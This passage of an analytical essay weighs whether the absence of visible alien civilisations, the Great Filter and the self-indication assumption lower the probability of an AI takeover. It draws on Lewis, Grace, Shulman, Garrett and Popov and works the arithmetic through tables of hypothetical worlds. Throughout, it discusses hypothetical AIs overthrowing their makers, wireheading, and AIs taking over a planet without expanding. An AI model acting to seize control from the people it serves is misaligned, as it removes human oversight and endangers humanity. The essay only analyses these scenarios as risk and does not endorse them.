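Ordinary work is also messier than a benchmark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

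Even so, these systems already do things that no animal except humans has done, such as writing computer programs, and their developers built them without rerunning evolution. If a hard step between animals and humans had also been a barrier for engineers, we would not expect AI to have come this far. In the earlier example, suppose present AI systems were 20 times more likely to exist without such a barrier than with one. The 17% chance of a barrier then falls to 1%, and the original 10% falls to about 0.6%. Once we account for present AI systems, learning that intelligence is rare raises the chance of a barrier by less than half a percentage point, compared with seven points before.

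Progress in AI is also very weak evidence about *q*. Today's leading models learned from human writing, which evolution never had, so their success doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. AI could be fairly easy to build even if our civilisation is the only one in the observable universe.

Nobody knows whether AI needs something engineers have not yet built to match the full range of human abilities. Current models are most obviously weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check. Rewarding a good choice of research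 direction is much harder, because people may not find out for years whether it was good.

Better ways of rewarding judgement might be enough to close this gap. But human judgement might instead depend on a mechanism that present systems lack and that evolution found only by luck. The rarity of intelligence would then be a slight reason to expect the last part of the problem to take longer, but we can't infer from rarity whether such a mechanism exists. A better test is whether present methods keep improving performance on tasks that are hard to check. OpenAI's researchers say that people still came up with most of the key ideas behind its recent models and are better than the models at recognising which ideas are worth pursuing. One researcher was not at all sure that this advantage would last.

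## Whether the absence of visible civilisations lowers the risk of an AI takeover

Even if AI is fairly easy to build, the absence of visible civilisations might still be reassuring. If many civilisations had lost control to AIs that then spread, we should see the results, or the AIs should have reached us. We see no sign of either, so perhaps such takeovers hardly ever happen.

Our observations of the sky limit only how many expanding optimisers there could be. That number depends on *q* multiplied by *a*, while the risk to a civilisation that already exists depends on *a* alone.

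### Why a hostile AI makes a poor Great Filter

Hanson wrote that we must allow for a substantial chance that some disaster will stop us from visibly using the resources of space. He added that this disaster could not be a hostile superintelligent AI, "because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis developed this remark in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012), arguing that an AI that destroys its makers and then spreads is itself an expanding civilisation, so it can't explain why we see none.

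Lewis concludes that two common beliefs, that most of the filter lies ahead of us and that AI is the main danger, count against each other. If most of the filter lies ahead, there have been many civilisations like ours, and none of them produced an expanding AI that we can see. Hostile AI is then unlikely to be what usually ends civilisations. Someone who is confident that AI is the main danger should therefore think that most of the filter lies behind us, because many civilisations would have produced many visible AIs. Lewis thinks this substantially reduces the share of the danger ahead that we should attribute to AI. He notes that it would not do so if, for example, a planet had only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing intelligent life, and a civilisation that did arise had only a one in ten chance of coming through the invention of advanced AI safely.

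One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a forum copy of the post, replied that researchers worried about AI had never offered it as an explanation for the silence and thought AI made the silence harder to explain. Another pointed out that a late filter would be bad news even if it wasn't AI, because some danger we have not identified would then be much more likely to stop us than an AI would.

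Armstrong argued in 2014 that a civilisation with advanced AI could easily settle the universe, so the filter must act before civilisations build it. Either the filter is already behind us, or AI is hard enough to build that something usually stops a civilisation first. The AI systems of 2026 make the second option less plausible than it was then. His argument now points more strongly to an early filter, which leaves *a* as high as it was.

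Armstrong's choice does not cover one narrow case, in which a disaster strikes nearly every civilisation just before it builds an AI able to spread. Civilisations need not invent things in the same order, so a disaster that nearly always came just before advanced AI would be a strange coincidence, unless work on AI caused it.

### A worked example with three worlds

Grace published a stronger version of the argument in 2010. If an AI from Earth takes over the reachable universe, then the Great Filter, which is whatever makes such expansion so rare, lies entirely behind us, and civilisations at our stage must be extremely rare. If nothing ever spreads from Earth, the filter may lie ahead and such civilisations may be common. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses on which more observers are in our situation, so it counts heavily against such a takeover.

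The size of the effect is easiest to see with three possible worlds:

- In the *lone world*, ours is the only civilisation, and it has a 30% chance of an AI takeover that then expands.
- In the *quiet world*, there are a million civilisations, and all of them end without expanding or losing control to an AI.
- In the *loud world*, there are a million civilisations, each with a 30% chance of an expanding takeover.

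Suppose the three worlds are equally likely at first, and that any expanding AI elsewhere would have reached us or become visible by now. In the loud world, the chance that none of the other 999,999 civilisations had produced one is less than one in 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, so seeing no such AI effectively rules out that world.

| | Lone world | Quiet world | Loud world | Chance of an expanding takeover here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
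| Before looking at the sky | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 20% |
| After seeing that it is empty | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 15% |
| After applying SIA as well | 1 in a million | almost 1 | 0 | 3 in 10 million |

The absence of visible civilisations by itself lowers the risk only from 20% to 15%. Nearly all of the total reduction comes from applying the self-indication assumption (SIA), because the quiet world has a million times as many civilisations in our position as the lone world.

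The risk within the lone world is 30% in every row. The overall figure falls because we become more confident that we live in the quiet world, where something else stops every civilisation. If biologists then proved that life almost never begins, we would know that we lived in the lone world, and the overall figure would return to 30%. In this example, learning that intelligence is rare raises our estimate of the risk of an AI takeover.

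Shulman used illustrative numbers to show how weak the argument is without SIA. He gave a 20% chance that intelligence is common and visible, 5% that it is common but invisible, 5% that it arises often but destroys itself, and 70% that it is rare. The empty sky rules out the first possibility. The chance that civilisations usually destroy themselves then rises only from 5% to 6.25%, while the chance that intelligence is rare rises from 70% to 87.5%. With SIA, the chance that intelligence is rare becomes negligible, which leaves even odds between invisible civilisations and self-destruction.

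### What else SIA would commit us to

Shulman's main reply is that SIA also gives us reason to think we are in a simulation. Advanced AI might run enormous numbers of simulations of people with experiences like ours, and SIA favours any hypothesis on which there are many such people.

In a variant of the lone world, the civilisation's AI goes on to simulate a trillion civilisations at our stage. If simulated people count as observers, SIA multiplies the odds of this world over the quiet one by a million. Even if we initially thought it a thousand times less likely, it would end up a thousand times more likely.

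This reverses the reassuring result, because SIA then favours a world in which somebody built a very powerful AI. It also weakens the evidence from the sky, since the sky we see would be part of the simulation. Shulman concludes that a follower of SIA should think AI is feasible outside the simulation but have no strong view about whether the filter there is early or late. He says Grace agrees that SIA leads to simulations. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd also has reason to distrust the figure of 3 in 10 million, because the same rule produced it.

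A tiny probability also doesn't settle what to do. Suppose we advise all the civilisations in the lone and quiet worlds, at the original even odds, on a precaution that lowers each civilisation's welfare by 1 unit. In the lone world, it reduces the risk of takeover from 30% to 29%. In the quiet world, it achieves nothing and lowers total welfare by a million units. For someone who cares about total welfare, the precaution is still worth taking if an expanding takeover would destroy more than about 100 million units, which it easily could with some 20 billion galaxies at stake.

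### Whether survivors would expand too

We see no AI that has overthrown its makers and spread through space, and no civilisation that has spread while keeping control of its AI. An AI that served its makers could build probes just as well as one that had overthrown them, and some of the makers would probably want to travel. The absence of visible civilisations is therefore evidence against both outcomes. Grace likewise argues that the filter and SIA make it less likely that space will be settled, whether peacefully by us or by a hostile AI.

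The absence of visible civilisations can be evidence for survival over takeover only if the two lead to different amounts of expansion. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI takes over and a 70% chance that people keep control, and we then learn that nothing will ever spread from Earth, which is roughly what SIA implies. The table shows how this would change the chance of a takeover.

| Chance that an AI spreads after a takeover | Chance that people who keep control spread | Chance of a takeover, if nothing spreads |
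|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 50% | 90% | 68% |

If people and a hostile AI are equally likely to spread to other planets, the absence of visible civilisations doesn't change the risk of an AI takeover. The risk falls if people are more inclined to stay home, perhaps because they would rather leave other planets alone. It rises if a hostile AI is more inclined to stay home, perhaps because its goal concerns only Earth.

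An AI with an unlimited goal would have a stronger reason to expand than most people have. But a takeover doesn't require such a goal, and a free society would contain billions of people with different plans, any of whom might launch a probe. We therefore can't infer much from the absence of visible civilisations about whether an AI takeover or a free society is more likely, unless we already know a good deal about what AIs and our descendants would want.

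### Takeovers that never leave the planet

The absence of visible civilisations also doesn't rule out a takeover by an AI that stays where it is. Commenters on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggested two ways this could happen.

An AI might work out how to set its own reward signal to the maximum, which researchers call *wireheading*, and then have no reason to expand to other stars. It might still need defences and spare power to protect the signal, but perhaps one solar system could supply them.

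The other is that the smallest set of industrial machines that can maintain itself might be too big to send to another star. A civilisation could then expand only as far as it could ship spare parts. Freitas's design for a 500-tonne replicator suggests that the set need not be so big, but nobody has built one. If this obstacle is real, it would keep an AI near its home star without making it any harder for the AI to take over its home planet.

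A fourth world, the *hidden world*, has a million civilisations, each with a 30% chance of a takeover that never leaves its planet. We would see an empty sky there too, and SIA raises the probability of the hidden and quiet worlds by the same factor. If the two were equally likely at first, the risk of some kind of takeover under SIA would be about 15%. Even if the hidden world were at first only a hundredth as likely as the quiet one, the risk would be about 0.3%, ten thousand times the earlier figure.

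If an AI took over, people on Earth would lose control whether or not it expanded into space. The absence of visible civilisations can therefore be strong evidence against takeovers only if nearly every AI that took over would also expand.

### The argument from being typical

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post, reaches a reassuring conclusion without SIA. It relies on the *Copernican principle*, the assumption that there is nothing special about our place in the universe, and on the observation that long-run trends often continue. The argument runs as follows:

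1. If AI keeps growing in power as it has so far, it will eventually have effects that astronomers could see from other stars, such as a star suddenly dimming.
2. Humanity is typical, so if this can happen here, it has happened in many other places.
3. Nobody has seen it.
4. Growth therefore usually stops before its effects become visible.

The post measures growth by energy use. Humanity's energy use has already risen by about seven powers of ten. It would have to rise by another three to match the energy available to a whole planet, or by another 13 to match the output of a star. The author expects something to stop this growth within the next five to seven powers of ten, but does not know what. It could be self-destruction, which the author considers a different danger from machines whose demand for resources never stops growing.

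One commenter objected that the post treats the lack of visible AIs as evidence about AI, but doesn't treat the lack of visible civilisations as evidence against the claim that civilisations are common. The empty sky shows that typicality and continued growth can't both be true, but it doesn't by itself show which is false.

Suppose we initially give a 90% chance that growth continues until it becomes visible, independently of how common civilisations are. If civilisations were common and growth continued, we should see signs of them. We see none, so we can rule that combination out.

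| Initial chance that civilisations like ours are common | Chance that growth continues, after seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 10% | 89% |

The argument is strong only for someone who is already nearly certain that civilisations are common. Our own existence, the biological evidence and the timing of evolution on Earth can't justify that certainty. Another commenter pointed out that our best catalogue covers only about 1% of the Milky Way's stars and that astronomers have searched few of those for waste heat. Allowing for what they might have missed would bring all four figures closer to 90%.

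Even if growth stops early, it may stop too late to prevent a takeover. To take over, an AI would need to control only one planet, which requires far less power than dimming a star. Suppose the limit is equally likely to fall in each of the next seven tenfold increases in energy use, and an AI could take over after the first. The chance that the limit came too late to prevent a takeover would then be six in seven. The author replied to similar objections that an AI is unlikely to destroy humanity and then stop for no reason before anyone could see it. But the post proposes a limit that stops everyone else, and that limit might stop an AI too.

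Bailey (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, a paper written for intelligence analysts. He uses the Copernican principle to dismiss the idea that life rarely begins. He thinks natural disasters are also unlikely to be the filter, citing an estimate that they have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. That leaves the dangers civilisations create themselves. He thinks climate change seems slow enough to respond to, and people have so far lived with nuclear weapons, which are hard to make. He therefore considers AI a leading candidate for the filter.

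The first steps of Bailey's argument don't rule out an early filter. A low yearly risk to a species that already exists is no evidence about how often chemistry produces life. He also points to the many rocky planets that telescopes have found, but their number shows only how many places life could have started, not how often it did. Because an early filter is still possible, the absence of visible civilisations gives no reason to look for an explanation among the dangers ahead.

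### Garrett's case for AI as the filter

The radio astronomer Garrett (2024) makes the most developed case for AI as the filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. Garrett argues that AI develops much faster than the ability to live on several planets, because AI is mainly a problem of computing and information, while settling space requires energy, materials and protection from a harsh environment. Superintelligence might arrive within decades, but a self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth could take centuries. A civilisation would therefore face its most dangerous invention while everyone still lived on one planet. Garrett expects most civilisations to collapse within 100 to 200 years of becoming detectable.

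He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. On optimistic assumptions, a new detectable civilisation appears in the Milky Way about once a century, so

*N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*,

where *L* is how many years a civilisation stays detectable. With *L* between 100 and 200, there would be only one or two such civilisations in the galaxy today. Garrett says this is consistent with the failure of radio searches.

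The silence would also be consistent with much longer lifetimes. If civilisations lasted a million years, *N* would be 10,000, or at most one civilisation for every 10 million stars. Astronomers could detect radio leakage like ours from only a few thousand of the nearest stars, so they would still most probably find nothing. Garrett also notes that biologists often prefer far lower estimates of how often life and intelligence arise. Under those estimates, the galaxy could be silent even if civilisations lasted for billions of years.

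The more serious problem is that a superintelligence that kills its makers would still exist afterwards. Garrett writes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy, so the AI would have every advantage he says its makers lacked. His argument explains the silence only if the AI also perishes or does not spread.

By Garrett's own numbers, that would have to happen almost every time. One new civilisation per century for five billion years makes 50 million civilisations. If each had even a one in 17 million chance of leaving behind an AI that spread through the galaxy, there would be a 95% chance that at least one had done so. Garrett also discusses wars fought with AI-controlled weapons, which could destroy both the makers and their machines. It is hard to believe that all 50 million civilisations ended in such wars,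 and any that did would not have suffered an AI takeover.

Garrett recommends regulating AI and settling other planets, so that people in one place could survive a disaster in another. Separate settlements would help against a war or an engineered disease, but less against a hostile AI, which could send a copy of itself to Mars by radio in less than half an hour.

This explanation for the silence is weak, but that is not evidence that AI is safe. Garrett's account of how a superintelligence might overthrow its makers could be correct for Earth even if no other civilisation has ever come close to building one.

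### Whether AIs would have any reason to travel

Garrett's explanation would be easier to defend if superintelligent AIs usually stayed home. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in a Russian science newspaper in May 2026 that they would. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Popov thinks civilisations eventually become too complicated for their members to run, so they hand more of the important decisions to AI. He thinks people dream of settling the galaxy largely for prestige and romance, and that a rational AI without those motives would have no reason to build an interstellar empire.

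*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio, who suggest that machine evolution will not involve natural selection and "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all".

Both suggestions show that an AI might stay in its own solar system, but they explain the absence of visible civilisations only if nearly all AIs do so. Rationality doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns how well an agent pursues its goals, not which goals it has. A perfectly rational paperclip maximiser would have reason to collect the iron in other solar systems. Selection could also resume once some machines copied themselves and others did not, because those that spread would become the most numerous.

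*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, which appeared in June 2026, accepts that a rational AI might reject prestige projects, but answers that it would still want backups. Anything confined to one solar system could be lost in a single catastrophe. The paper reduces the decision to an inequality:

*pV* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of such a catastrophe in a billion years, *V* is the value the AI places on surviving it, and *c* is the cost of sending backups elsewhere.

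Sending probes to other stars could take very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. Launching one a year would eventually reach all of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years, and would take an average of only 1.4 megawatts, less than a large wind turbine can produce. Real launches would waste energy, and the probes would also have to brake, but a civilisation with industry in space could easily supply even a hundred times as much power. If the probes built a few more at each stop, they could cross the galaxy in about ten million years.

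Suppose an AI counts everything it has as 1 unit, faces a one in a thousand chance of losing it all, and can send backups using a ten-millionth of a unit. The expected benefit of the backups is then 10,000 times what the AI uses to send them.

The inequality assumes that a backup removes the danger without creating a new one. A distant copy might change its goals, as colonists might, and come back as a rival. If an AI thought this more likely than a catastrophe at home, it could rationally refuse to send anything. The paper proposes limits on how often probes may copy themselves, with local checks and a way to shut them down, but nobody at home could enforce those limits across light years. Some careful AIs might therefore stay put, but it is much less plausible that every AI would, whatever its goals and its assessment of the danger.

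Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, expects falling birth rates to end most civilisations. He infers from the absence of visible machines that their machines never become conscious, because conscious machines would colonise the universe. But a machine could copy itself from star to star without being conscious, and if civilisations are rare, we would see no machines whether or not they were conscious.

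If Popov is right, the absence of visible civilisations loses most of its value as evidence about AI takeovers. In his account, AI already makes a civilisation's most important decisions, and this has no visible effects. An astronomer on Earth could not tell whether the civilisation's members had handed over that power willingly and could still take it back, or had lost it for good.
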